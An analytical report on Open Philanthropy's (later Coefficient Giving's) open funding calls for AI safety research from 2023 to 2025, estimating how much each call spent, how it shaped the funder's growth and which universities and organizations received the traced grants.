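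| Model transparency | Using what goes on inside a model to predict, monitor or change its behavior | Monitoring a model's internal activity; benchmarks for interpretability; more transparent designs | 7 (1 starred, 1 daggered) |
| Trust from first principles | Predicting behavior from theory, without having to understand a particular model in every detail | Estimating the chance of rare misbehavior; explaining why models handle new cases well or badly | 2 (1 starred) |
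| Alternative approaches | Work that does not fit the other clusters | Clearer thinking about the risks; new plans for controlling superhuman AI | 2 (both daggered) |

Open Philanthropy gave both scenarios a prominent place in the call but leaned toward the nearer one. Six of the eight stars went to areas in the first two clusters, where researchers mostly look for bad behavior in language models they can already experiment on. The area most directly concerned with superhuman AI had a dagger. Open Philanthropy explained in its guide to the research areas that this kind of work was promising in the abstract but had not made clear progress, and that its staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. It expected to consider planning grants of three or six months there, so that applicants could develop an idea before asking for the full amount.

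Open Philanthropy also said that the list favored subjects its own evaluators knew and was not meant to rank the most important research. It would fund some work outside the list but would give priority to the listed subjects.

The guide offered about a hundred example projects and set out detailed criteria for individual areas. For instance, a project on jailbreaks had to look for cases in which a model competently pursues a forbidden goal. Cases of mere confusion did not qualify, because Open Philanthropy expected developers to fix those anyway as they made their models more capable. Open Philanthropy cared most about bad behavior that nobody had tried to provoke.

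A commenter on the guide welcomed the call but complained that it included little on how to build a system that does what its developer intended. He thought most of the list was either evaluation or basic science that might prove useful later. He wanted more work on training methods, including ones in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. He admitted that AI companies are better placed to do this work, because it needs a lot of computing power and nearly state-of-the-art models. But he argued that universities and nonprofits have so many more researchers that some of them should try.

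Another commenter doubted that this would help, arguing that companies would develop such a method without charitable money if it made models more useful, and would probably not adopt it if it didn't. The first commenter replied that a company would get poor results if it tried the method only after a problem had appeared, and much better ones if researchers had already refined it over repeated attempts. The second later wrote that he had been at least partly wrong. A philanthropic grant is worth most when it pays for research that companies will eventually need but have no present reason to do, and it is hard to know in advance which research that is.

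### From 300 words to a decision

Graduate students were eligible and could ask for computing costs alone, for example to run a large experiment on jailbreaks. Applicants first described their project in a 300-word expression of interest, and could submit a separate one for each additional idea. Open Philanthropy expected to reply within two weeks, either rejecting the application, asking for changes to the form, or inviting a full proposal with research plans, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough. For a larger one, staff would want to discuss their main doubts with the applicant. They aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the full proposal, and the grant would be paid once the legal checks were complete.

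This promise was more generous than the one in the capability evaluations call, which followed much the same steps as the governance call. Applicants to the capability evaluations call could wait up to three weeks after submitting a full proposal to learn whether an investigation would begin, and Open Philanthropy gave no target for the final decision. It also listed the time for a first reply as two weeks in one part of the call and three in another.

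The technical call's timetable did not quite fit its budget plan. An applicant who sent the first form on the last day, 15 April, could expect an answer by the end of the month. Open Philanthropy recommended submitting the full proposal within six weeks of the invitation, which would be by about 10 June. A decision two months later would come around 10 August, but the five months for spending the money ended in early July. In the earlier copy of the call, Open Philanthropy had promised a decision within two months of the application, which would have fit better.

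Open Philanthropy also relaxed the schedule as it went along. It accepted first forms during a grace period that ended on 15 July, but it set a high bar for new applicants and warned that replies would be slow, because most of the staff had moved on to later stages of the work. It dropped the 15 July deadline for full proposals and kept considering them into August and September, though with a rising bar. Some of the money was therefore probably committed after the planned five months, but this does not change the 2025 total if the decisions came before the end of the year.

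Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million. At the top of that range, $40 million would pay for eight grants, and at the bottom for 800. The money could take five forms:

- research expenses, such as computing or access to commercial models, for which some decisions could be faster
- a single project, usually lasting six months to two years
- start-up money for a new academic laboratory
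- general support for an existing research organization outside a university
- money to found such an organization, or to start a new team within one

### What had changed since 2023

The upper end of the grant range rose from $3 million in the 2023 benchmark call to $5 million in both new calls. The lower end fell from $300,000 to $200,000 for capability evaluations and to $50,000 for technical safety. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million through the technical call, well above the $27 million in total that it had funded through the two 2023 calls by the time they closed. The forum announcement of the capability evaluations call gave no total, so we can't calculate how much Open Philanthropy intended to spend in 2025.

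The range of eligible work was also much wider. The 2023 benchmark call was limited to benchmarks, while its 2025 successor also covered research on how to interpret test results and proposals for giving outsiders access. It included some subjects from the 2023 call on real-world impacts, such as controlled trials of how much AI helps people and the collection of real examples of what models can do. The technical call covered studies of jailbreaks and of whether models have stable values, both of which had been ineligible as benchmark projects in 2023.

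The new calls were narrower in the benchmarks they would fund. In 2023 Open Philanthropy had wanted to know how soon AI would change the world, for better or worse. By 2025 it wanted benchmarks to show whether AI had become dangerous, so new ones had to measure abilities directly relevant to a catastrophe, and it preferred specific dangerous skills to general ones. The Carnegie Mellon benchmark of ordinary office work would have struggled to get funding under these criteria.

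The clearest change from 2023 was the invitation to found organizations. Anyone could apply to the 2023 calls, but they were for projects, and neither offered money to set up an institution. The 2025 governance call generally discouraged new organizations with several broad aims. The technical call offered to pay for new research institutes, though with more checks and a higher bar than for other grants. This could greatly affect total spending, because an institute, unlike a project such as a benchmark, needs money every year for as long as it survives.

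### What would have counted as high demand

Although the technical call was partly an experiment to measure demand, Open Philanthropy did not say how many applications would count as a lot. It came closest when it offered to spend substantially more than $40 million if the quality of applications allowed. On that basis, demand would have been high if the proposals worth funding had totaled clearly more than $40 million, and low if the staff had struggled to find that much to fund.

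We would learn much less from the number of first forms, since they took little effort and applicants could submit several. An academic looking for a job could ask for start-up funds for a laboratory and then join a company instead. The guide's hundred example projects also gave people ideas they might not have had on their own, so the call could create some of the demand it was meant to measure.

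A disappointing response would have been just as hard to interpret, because potential applicants might not have noticed the call. One forum reader had not recognized the announcement of the capability evaluations call as important because the user who posted it went only by initials. The reader did recognize the importance of the technical call, which carried the full names of three people known to work at Open Philanthropy.

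For some sense of scale, a call for alignment research by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 for full applications and announced a first group of 60 grantees, with £27 million available in all. If Open Philanthropy had found 60 projects worth funding at an average of about $670,000, it would have spent its $40 million. The evidence of high demand would have been good projects left unfunded when that money ran out, rather than the number of applications.

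## What the funder says it spent

Open Philanthropy reported total spending for each of the 2023 calls when it closed them. For the three later calls, the best evidence from the funder is its yearly spending on AI safety, much of which was unrelated to any call.

### Closing figures for the 2023 calls

Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark call on 26 July 2024, after funding $25 million in grants, according to Coefficient Giving. It had closed the companion call on 3 May, after funding $2 million. In that call's closing notice, now at the top of Coefficient Giving's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*, it mentioned only one of those grants, which was for a panel of experts who would forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects.

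Benchmarks therefore received more than twelve times as much as productivity trials, polls, interviews, forecasts and everything else the companion call invited, combined. Open Philanthropy had warned that it was more likely to reject proposals for that other work, and the totals suggest that it followed through. $25 million would pay for between 9 and 83 benchmark projects at the grant sizes it expected.

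Berger later wrote that the technical safety team spent roughly $25 million on benchmarks for LLM agents in 2024. He may have taken the number from the closing notice, so it isn't an independent check. But his statement suggests that nearly all the money was spent in 2024, even though the call opened in late 2023. The final total could be a little higher if Open Philanthropy approved some of the remaining applications after July.

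### The three later calls

Coefficient Giving closed the governance call on 25 January 2026 to free staff for more active grantmaking. It said it was pleased with the applications it had funded and expected its total giving to AI governance to keep growing that year. It thought it would probably open more governance calls but had not decided when. The closing notice doesn't give the total spent or the number of applications. A total would also have to be split by year before we could compare it with yearly spending, because the call was open in three calendar years.

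The capability evaluations call is harder to separate from the others. On 14 April 2025, two weeks after the deadline, Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) invited anyone with a suitable proposal to send it to the governance call instead, so some evaluation projects may have received money as governance applications. In its November 2025 newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) announced a grant to UC Berkeley for a benchmark of how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks. It had requested this kind of project in the capability evaluations call, but it did not mention a call or an amount in the newsletter entry.

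The only figures for the technical safety call are for planned spending. Coefficient Giving said it planned to spend roughly $40 million, and Berger said at least that much a month after the launch. A year later, he wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the call had "helped" to more than triple the team's giving, but he did not give a total for the call.

This letter, the newsletter, the closing notices, the team's hiring notice and posts by its staff are the most likely sources of totals and application numbers, but none has either figure for the governance call or the two 2025 calls. Coefficient Giving may have given those figures elsewhere.

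A hiring notice from Coefficient Giving, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), still gives some evidence about demand. In it, the team reported "substantial interest" from researchers throughout the year. The team was having to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, and wanted more staff to investigate more of them and perhaps keep a future call open permanently. This comes close to showing that good projects went unfunded, which would be a sign of high demand. But a proposal that looks promising in 300 words may prove weak when investigated, and a team that is hiring has a reason to stress how much work there is.

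We couldn't estimate the sums from a count of applications, because staff sometimes persuade people to ask for much more. *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025) describes a researcher, Jason Gross, who asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to make grander plans, and after several conversations gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to found something in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should. This was about a year before Mendel's post, so probably before the technical call opened, but the same could happen to an application from the call.

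### What the technical safety team granted

The technical safety team funded the benchmark grants and ran the technical call, so its yearly total is the natural one to compare with them. There are several versions of that total. The most recent, from the Coefficient Giving CEO's letter, is $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, gives a rounder figure for 2025 in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a MATS fellowship with the team.

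| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Berger, March 2025 | about $50 million | not given |
| Coefficient Giving, hiring notice, November 2025 | $40 million | over $130 million expected |
| Mendel, late 2025 | $40 million | over $140 million expected |
| Coefficient Giving, CEO's letter, March 2026 | $46 million | $157 million |
| MATS, fellowship advertisement | not given | over $150 million |

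The differences for 2025 are easy to explain, since the team made both forecasts before the year ended. The differences for 2024 are harder to explain, because every figure was published after that year had ended. Some of the gap may be due to rounding. The figures may also cover different grants, since Berger wrote of money "committed" to research projects, while the hiring notice refers to grants the team "made". Whichever figure we use for 2024, the team's grants grew three- to fourfold by 2025.

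The 2025 total covers more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each. That average is toward the lower end of the technical call's range of $50,000 to $5 million, so the call could easily account for a large share of the grants. It could still account for a small share of the money, because the team also gave general support to established organizations such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI, and a few large renewals can involve more money than a hundred small grants.

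### The wider AI safety total

The larger figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which says the funder committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Security includes protecting AI models from theft, and field-building means the training, fellowships and events that bring people into the field.

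Governance is not on this list. Money from the governance call is therefore probably missing from both totals, and an estimate of everything the funder spent on AI safety would have to be higher. The wider total presumably does include a grant to Arcadia Impact for a fellowship on technical AI governance, because Open Philanthropy's November 2025 newsletter listed it under the capacity-building program, which does the field-building. Money from the capability evaluations call could be included or left out, since Open Philanthropy presented the work as technical but referred late applicants to the governance call.

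If the wider total includes everything the technical team granted, and the funder counted both in the same way, we can divide up the rise. Technical grants rose by $111 million, from $46 million to $157 million. Funding for security and field-building outside the technical team rose by $72 million, from $122 million to $194 million. So about 60% of the growth was in technical safety research, where Open Philanthropy had a large call open in 2025. The other 40% was mostly in areas that the five calls did not cover, although Open Philanthropy had separate open calls for field-building. Berger mentions two from 2024, one for programs and events.

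AI safety spending also grew faster than the rest of the funder's work. Coefficient Giving recommended $650 million in grants across all causes in 2024 and directed just over $1 billion in 2025. AI safety spending, excluding governance, rose from about 26% of the total to about 35%. These shares are rough because "recommended" and "directed" may not mean quite the same thing.

Neither the wider series nor the technical one goes back to 2023, because Coefficient Giving starts its comparison with 2024 and Berger gives no figure for 2023 in his review of 2024. We therefore can't tell from the funder's totals whether spending rose after it opened the first two calls, and for 2023 we have to rely on outsiders' counts of the published grants.

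### How much of the growth the calls explain

In 2024, the benchmark call accounted for about half of the technical safety team's commitments, $25 million out of roughly $50 million. The share is 54% or 63% if the team's lower figures for the year are used. All three shares assume that the whole $25 million was approved in 2024 and that the team's total includes it. The benchmark grants were only about 15% of the funder's wider AI safety total of $168 million.

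Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million on the technical call over five months, an average of $8 million a month, compared with about $4 million a month for the whole technical team in 2024. But staff were still considering full proposals in August and September, and if the spending took eight months, the average would be $5 million a month. The team averaged $13 million a month in 2025, so it must have made a lot of other grants as well, or else the call went well over its budget.

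If the funder committed the $40 million it planned for the technical call, and approved all of those grants in 2025, the call accounts for about 22% of the $183 million rise in the wider total, or 36% of the $111 million rise in technical grants. These shares also assume that the funder would not have made any of the grants without the call. That is the least realistic of the three assumptions, since the staff might have found some of the same researchers anyway.

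The 22% also doesn't account for the call money already in the 2024 total, about $27 million from the two earlier calls. Without any call grants, the totals would have been $141 million in 2024 and $311 million in 2025. Spending would still have risen by $170 million, a slightly faster growth rate than the actual one. By this measure, the calls added only $13 million to the rise, or 7%. The 22% is an estimate of how much smaller the rise would have been without the technical call, while the 7% is the share of the rise that came from giving more money through calls than the year before.

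Both percentages depend heavily on the $40 million, and there is reason to think the real sum was larger. If it was $40 million, the team's other grants came to $117 million in 2025, more than five times the about $21 million it gave in 2024 for work other than benchmarks. Such growth is possible, but it would then be odd for the CEO to single out the call. The table shows how the result changes if the call exceeded its plan, though only the $40 million is the funder's own figure.

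| Technical call's total | Share of the $183 million rise | Share after subtracting 2024's call money | Technical grants outside the call, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 22% | 7% | $117 million |
| $60 million | 33% | 18% | $97 million |
| $80 million | 44% | 29% | $77 million |
| $100 million | 55% | 40% | $57 million |

Even at twice the planned amount, the call would account for less than half of the rise in the wider total. Spending on the call would have to reach about $92 million to account for half, even if we ignore the previous year's call money. These percentages exclude the capability evaluations call, so they are too low if its grants were large and the funder counted them as technical work.

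The call may also have increased spending that its own total would not include. Coefficient Giving changed its approval process for the technical call so that the team could move faster, and by March 2026 other teams were considering a similar change. If another team approved a grant sooner because of this, the call would be partly responsible, even though the grantee never applied to it.

On the other hand, a call needs people to read the applications, and the technical team had recently hired some. Mendel wrote in late 2025 that the team had tripled its headcount in a year and roughly tripled the amount it granted. A fellow grantmaker commented that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer grants in interpretability and theory, which the commenter knew much less well than Mendel did. The same call with a third of the staff would probably have moved much less money. Both were trying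 to recruit grantmakers, which gave them a reason to emphasize staff, but the hiring notice also describes limited staff time as a regular bottleneck. The call and the new staff each made the other more productive, so we can't neatly divide the growth between them.

None of the five calls covered biosecurity, but Coefficient Giving slightly more than doubled its grants in that field, from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, as it did with AI safety. The comparison is rough and the evidence weak, because the amounts are much smaller and biosecurity has its own needs. Still, it shows that the funder could double its giving to a cause in a year without a big AI call.

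### Growth after the calls had closed

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would spend their time creating organizations that could absorb more money later. But within months it was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, nearly three times the 2025 figure. It committed $352 million in August alone, $1 million more than in the whole of 2025.

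August was exceptional, but if the total for 2026 comes to exactly $1 billion, the other eleven months will still average about $59 million, double the monthly average for 2025. The $1 billion total is a forecast, and it covers the same areas as the earlier totals, so it also appears to leave out governance.

Much of this money was in very large grants. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Most of the grants above $20 million it had ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks, a category that also includes biosecurity, were from 2026.

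Averaged over their terms, the Redwood funding is about $35 million a year and the Epoch AI funding about $23 million. The Epoch AI grant may not be part of the $1 billion, since Berger had listed Epoch AI among the governance team's grantees. The announcement doesn't give dates for the three grants, so it is unclear whether they explain what happened in August.

None of the five calls was open after January 2026, so they can't have brought in many new applicants that year. Coefficient Giving instead encouraged existing grantees to propose bigger budgets, looked for founders and shortened its investigations. An applicant to the 2025 technical call could have waited 12 days for a reply to a 300-word form. Coefficient Giving took the same time after a first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman was setting up to draw top mathematicians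 into AI safety.

The calls may still have contributed to the 2026 total. A researcher who won a first grant through the technical call could have come back a year later for a much bigger one. Coefficient Giving would have treated the second grant as a renewal and not counted the money toward the call.

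## What the grant records show about who was funded

Public records link 18 grants to the five calls. Sixteen have published amounts, totaling about $14 million, and universities received roughly three quarters of that. But 14 of the 18 grants came from the 2023 benchmark call, so we know far less about who received funding through the later calls.

### What the databases leave out

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each kept a public database of grants. An entry normally gives the recipient, the subject area, the date and the amount. Open Philanthropy mentioned open calls only in the short summaries that came with most entries. It stopped writing these summaries in mid-2025, while it was deciding on applications to that year's calls.

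Coefficient Giving publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months. The delay has several causes. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the communications team drafted each page, the grant investigator approved it, and the grantee sometimes reviewed it. Pages could then sit in a backlog or wait until the grantee had issued its own press release. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* asks grantees not to talk publicly about a grant until the money has arrived. A count made in January will therefore miss some of the previous autumn's grants.

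Some grants never appear in the database. Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for withholding one: the grantee might live under a government that targets people who run charitable projects, might work on a contentious political issue where publicity would help opponents, or might want privacy. The political reason is the most relevant here, since the governance call paid for work on laws and government policy. The database also generally omits grants from that call that other donors funded. A shortage of governance grants in the database is therefore weak evidence that few were made.

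Individual grantees are hard to trace because Open Philanthropy stopped naming most of them in 2023, though it continued to publish the grant amounts.

The recorded amounts can also change. Good Ventures' *Harmony Intelligence — LLM Moneymaking Benchmark* lists $54,270 for a grant awarded in June 2024, and notes that the amount was updated a year later but doesn't give the old amount. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2024)* has a similar note about a $1.68 million grant to a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $522,036 for Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organization, while Open Philanthropy lists a total of $580,236 for two grants. One site may have added a second grant that the other had not, but neither explains the difference.

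A grant may have come through an open call even if its entry doesn't name one, because some copies of an entry omit the call. Open Philanthropy's *Trustees of Boston University — LLM Research Benchmark* attributes the grant to the benchmark call, but Good Ventures' page of the same title doesn't. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*, which reproduces the funder's text, attributes a Stanford grant to the call. Open Philanthropy's page of that title confirms the recipient, amount and purpose but doesn't name a call.

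### Two counts by outsiders

In October 2024, Thomas Barnes counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants in the public database for that year so far. About $19 million of it, or 68%, went to evaluations and benchmarks. But Open Philanthropy had said in July that its benchmark call had funded $25 million. At least $6 million of that must have been missing from his count or listed in it under another category, most likely because of the delay in publishing grants.

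His total is also well below the $40 million to $50 million that the funder later reported for its technical team in 2024. He counted with more than two months of the year left, and some of the grants already made weren't yet public. The 68% fairly describes the grants published by October, but it is too high for the whole year if the funder's figures are right. The benchmark call had stopped taking applications, so a larger share of the later grants presumably went to other subjects.

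According to a 2026 count, two Coefficient Giving funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities Fund, made 226 public grants totaling about $400 million in 2025. The funder's own figure was $351 million. The difference in scope can explain the gap. The funder's figure appears to leave out governance, which the count includes, and the GCR Opportunities Fund may also have paid for work unrelated to AI.

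If both figures date grants in the same way, governance and any work unrelated to AI together received at least the difference between them, about $49 million. This is a lower limit because the count leaves out unpublished grants, while the funder's total presumably includes them. It is rough because the $400 million is rounded.

The number of grants is harder to reconcile. The technical safety team alone made more than 200 grants in 2025. If the 226 were a complete list, fewer than 26 would be left for governance, security and field-building for the whole year. But Good Ventures' *Grants Database* has at least six grants for governance or training from June 2025 alone, including two for cybersecurity and AI safety bootcamps and one for a governance workshop. The public lists must omit many of the technical team's grants or combine several in one entry. Since the count's total is still large,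 the missing grants were probably small, the kind an open call with a $50,000 minimum would produce.

### Fourteen grants from the benchmark call

Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Software Engineering LLM Benchmark*, a typical entry, lists a grant of $1,045,620 awarded in May 2024 through the request for proposals on benchmarks. The grant was for a project led by Assistant Professor Karthik Narasimhan to test how well LLM agents do software engineering. Critics later objected to the grant because Narasimhan also develops agents.

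Thirteen more grants have the same attribution, which brings the total to $13.7 million, or 55% of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy reported. It had wanted benchmarks that would show whether agents could soon replace people in large professions, cause large-scale destruction or greatly speed up research, and the grants cover all three.

Research received the most money, about 41%, across six grants. The largest went to a nonprofit, the Center for Open Science. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* describes its two-year project on how well models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific studies. The other five grants funded tests of models on AI research. Professor Arvind Narayanan led one of these projects, according to Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*. Tatsunori Hashimoto's project at Stanford was a large experiment on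 whether agents can generate good ideas for machine-learning research, and a Boston University team tested whether models could do such research.

The last two research grants may have supported the same line of work. Open Philanthropy's *Matthew Kenney — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking* and Good Ventures' *Algorithmic Research Group — Language Model Capabilities Benchmarking (2024)* describe their projects in almost the same words. The second mentions support from September 2023, two months before the call opened, so not all of the call's grantees were newcomers.

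Another 37% went to two benchmarks for hacking, which received the two largest grants. Percy Liang led the Stanford project (Good Ventures, *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). New York University's partner on the other was New Foundry (Good Ventures, *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*).

The remaining 22% paid for tests of other work, such as the office tasks in Carnegie Mellon's benchmark. Like Princeton, a team under Koushik Sen worked on software engineering, according to Good Ventures' *University of California, Berkeley — Software Engineering Benchmark*. Good Ventures' *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* lists a gift to a charity that raises money in the United States for the University of Cambridge. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — Forecasting Benchmark* lists a $100,000 grant to support the institute's collaboration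 with the lab of Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley.

The smallest of the fourteen grants went to Harmony Intelligence, for the benchmark closest to the call's most ambitious example, an AI system that makes a million dollars.

| Grantee and subject | Kind of grantee | Awarded | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, hacking | University | July 2024 | $2,937,000 | Good Ventures |
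| New York University, hacking | University | July 2024 | $2,077,350 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton, software engineering | University | May 2024 | $1,045,620 | Good Ventures |
| Stanford, research ideas | University | May 2024 | $880,000 | Good Ventures |
| Princeton, AI research | University | September 2024 | $863,143 | Open Philanthropy |
| Boston University, AI research | University | July 2024 | $756,396 | Good Ventures |
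| UC Berkeley, software engineering | University | August 2024 | $739,866 | Good Ventures |
| Carnegie Mellon, office work on the web | University | March 2024 | $547,452 | Longterm Wiki |
| Cambridge, data science | University | July 2024 | $517,693 | Good Ventures |
| Center for Open Science, scientific research | Nonprofit | July 2024 | $1,700,000 | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting Research Institute, forecasting | Nonprofit | — | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |
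| Algorithmic Research Group, AI research | Probably a company | August 2024 | $1,052,500 | Good Ventures |
| Harmony Intelligence, making money | Probably a company | June 2024 | $54,270 | Good Ventures |
| Matthew Kenney, AI research | Individual | — | $397,350 | Open Philanthropy |

The databases don't give a grantee's legal form, so classifying two grantees as companies is a judgment. The median grant was about $810,000. Two grants were below the funder's stated usual minimum of $300,000, and none was above the $3 million maximum, though the grant for Stanford's hacking benchmark came close.

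Nine of the fourteen grants, with 76% of the money, went to seven universities, all of them already well known. Princeton and Stanford each won two. Anyone could fill in the application form, but on this evidence that did not lead to funding for obscure institutions. The databases list only the winners, so we can't tell whether such institutions applied and lost or never applied.

### The missing $11 million

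Three other grants appear to have come through the same call. Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"* includes $1,721,079 for a hacking benchmark at the University of Maryland in October 2024 and $622,167 for a project at Oxford in September on replicating research with LLMs. Open Philanthropy lists $400,000 to Straumli for another hacking benchmark, led by Paul Bricman. All three amounts are within the call's range.

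The two dates are later than the call's closing date of 26 July, but the grants could still have come from the call. The grants to Berkeley, Algorithmic Research Group and Narayanan's team at Princeton all have award dates in August or September, and the funder attributed all three to the call. Evidently the call stopped taking new applications when it closed, and some awards were made later.

These three grants bring the total to $16.4 million, about two thirds of the $25 million. The remaining $8.6 million would pay for about nine grants of average size. The remaining grants may be in the database without any mention of the call, or among those the funder did not publish.

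Universities received 76% of the money in the traced grants, but their share of the full $25 million could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the untraced money went to them, to 87%, if all of it did. The lower figure rises to 51% if the Maryland and Oxford grants belong to the call, so universities probably received at least half of the money.

### What we can trace from the other four calls

Grant records link two grants to the 2023 call on real-world impacts. Hong Shen and Fei Fang received $266,805 in May 2024, one of two grants for their work collecting and classifying the ways people use language models, according to Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University — LLM Use Case Database*. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Research on LLM Use* lists $115,887 for surveys and interviews, led by David Moss, on how different groups use and perceive the models at work and in daily life.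 This report's only source for the Rethink Priorities grant is the wiki's copy of Open Philanthropy's entry.

Together they account for about 19% of the $2 million granted through the call. They match the polls, interviews and case studies the funder had suggested. A $54,650 grant to Ali Merali in July 2024 for economics research on the effects of larger AI models would also have suited the call, but Good Ventures lists it without naming a call.

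The best evidence of who was funded through the technical safety call is a university notice of 2 September 2025, reprinted by Granted AI. It reports that Huan Sun, a computer scientist at Ohio State University, won two grants. One funds a search for cases in which an agent that operates a computer pursues the wrong goal without being given a harmful instruction. The other funds research on basic limits of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. One such limit is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B can't work out that B is A. The notice doesn't give the grant amounts.

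These were the first Open Philanthropy grants to anyone at Ohio State, so the call reached a new institution. But Sun had already won a grant earlier that year from Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, for work on defending similar agents against attacks. Researchers like her might well have found money elsewhere for at least some of their projects.

Other entries closely match the call in subject. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* asked for work on encoded reasoning, in which a model hides meaning in its written reasoning. Good Ventures' list has two grants for this work in June 2025, about four months after the call opened: $244,614 to the research organization Meridian and $218,000 to the University of Maryland. Meridian also received $396,000 that month for research on emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after a model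 is trained on something narrow. If the call produced these grants, its typical award may have been much smaller than a benchmark grant, but three grants from one month are too few to say so with any confidence.

Some grants may also have come from the capability evaluations call, though none of their entries mentions it. UC Berkeley received $3,390,000 in June 2025 for a benchmark of cyberattacks, presumably the grant that the funder announced in its November newsletter. Stanford received $1,922,145 in the same month for "robust AI benchmarks". The largest of these possible grants is $10,943,400 for OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. According to Good Ventures, the money is for two years of work on secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip that could let outsiders test a company's model without obtaining a copy.

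OpenMined's project closely fits the call's aims for outside access, but the grant is more than twice the call's $5 million maximum and follows earlier support from 2023, so it could easily be an ordinary renewal. A match in subject can be misleading, as with a $615,000 grant to the University of Illinois for audits using zero-knowledge proofs, a way to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such work was also among the call's aims. But Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists the grant next to others labeled February 2025, when the call had only just opened, so the funder had probably started looking into it before then.

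No grant can be traced to the governance call, although Coefficient Giving said when it closed the call that it had funded applications. The lack of summaries after mid-2025 explains only part of this, since the call opened in 2024. Coefficient Giving may have withheld some grants from publication for political reasons, and other donors may have paid for some. Coefficient Giving may also never have routinely mentioned this call, though it did so for the call that funded the benchmark grants.

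This table combines the 18 grants from all the calls.

| Kind of grantee | Grants traced | With a known amount | Total | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | 12 | 10 | $10,631,325 | $810,000 |
| Existing nonprofits | 3 | 3 | $1,915,887 | $116,000 |
| Probable companies | 2 | 2 | $1,106,770 | $553,000 |
| Individuals | 1 | 1 | $397,350 | $397,000 |
| New organizations | 0 | 0 | — | — |
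| All | 18 | 16 | $14,051,332 | $748,000 |

The table shows no new organizations, but this is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy funded none. Only the technical call offered funding to start them, and the table includes just two of its grants.

### The largest grants outside the calls

By contrast, the biggest AI grants in the lists for the first half of 2025, shown below, have no call named in their entries. Four of the six either exceeded the normal maximum of any call that could have covered the work or funded training, which was not the main purpose of any of the five calls.

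| Grantee | Purpose | Amount | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | General support for an organization that runs AI safety courses | $25,649,888 | Good Ventures |
| OpenMined | Secure enclaves for testing models | $10,943,400 | Good Ventures |
| Center for a New American Security | A think tank's program on AI security and stability | $8,324,325 | Good Ventures |
| University of Oxford | Its AI Governance Initiative | $5,423,018 | Open Philanthropy |
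| Epoch AI | General support | $4,132,488 | Open Philanthropy |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Research on AI trends and impacts | $3,600,000 | Open Philanthropy |

The BlueDot grant was slightly larger than everything the benchmark call had funded by the time it closed. The six grants total $58 million. The two universities received 16% of that, and nonprofits outside universities received the rest. About half of the $58 million was general support.

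This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it sets a few very large grants against call grants of every size. But the two largest benchmark grants went to universities, so size alone can't explain the contrast. The subject of the work probably matters more. Professors and their students routinely produce benchmarks, and few universities would run a national security program or train thousands of people in AI safety.

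Universities also received grants with no call mentioned in the records, in amounts similar to the benchmark grants. Northeastern University received $1,095,017 for interpretability research in May 2024, the University of Texas at Austin $885,000 for AI safety research that December, and a Berkeley laboratory $775,000 around early 2025. Academic groups seem to have received about a million dollars each, however they came to the funder's attention, while the largest sums went to organizations with permanent staff to pay.

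By spring 2025, Open Philanthropy's AI program had given more than $450 million in more than 320 grants, or about $1.4 million per grant. The fourteen benchmark grants averaged just under $1 million. A call that mainly reaches academic groups can therefore add many grantees but only a modest share of the spending, and one renewal for a large organization can be larger than all of their grants combined.

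## What the grantees produced, and whether benchmarks speed up AI development

The 2023 benchmark call accounted for a modest share of Open Philanthropy's spending, but it paid for several tests that researchers and AI companies later used. Some people objected to the grants because a test that helps the public see how capable an agent is can also help developers improve it.

### Hacking contests

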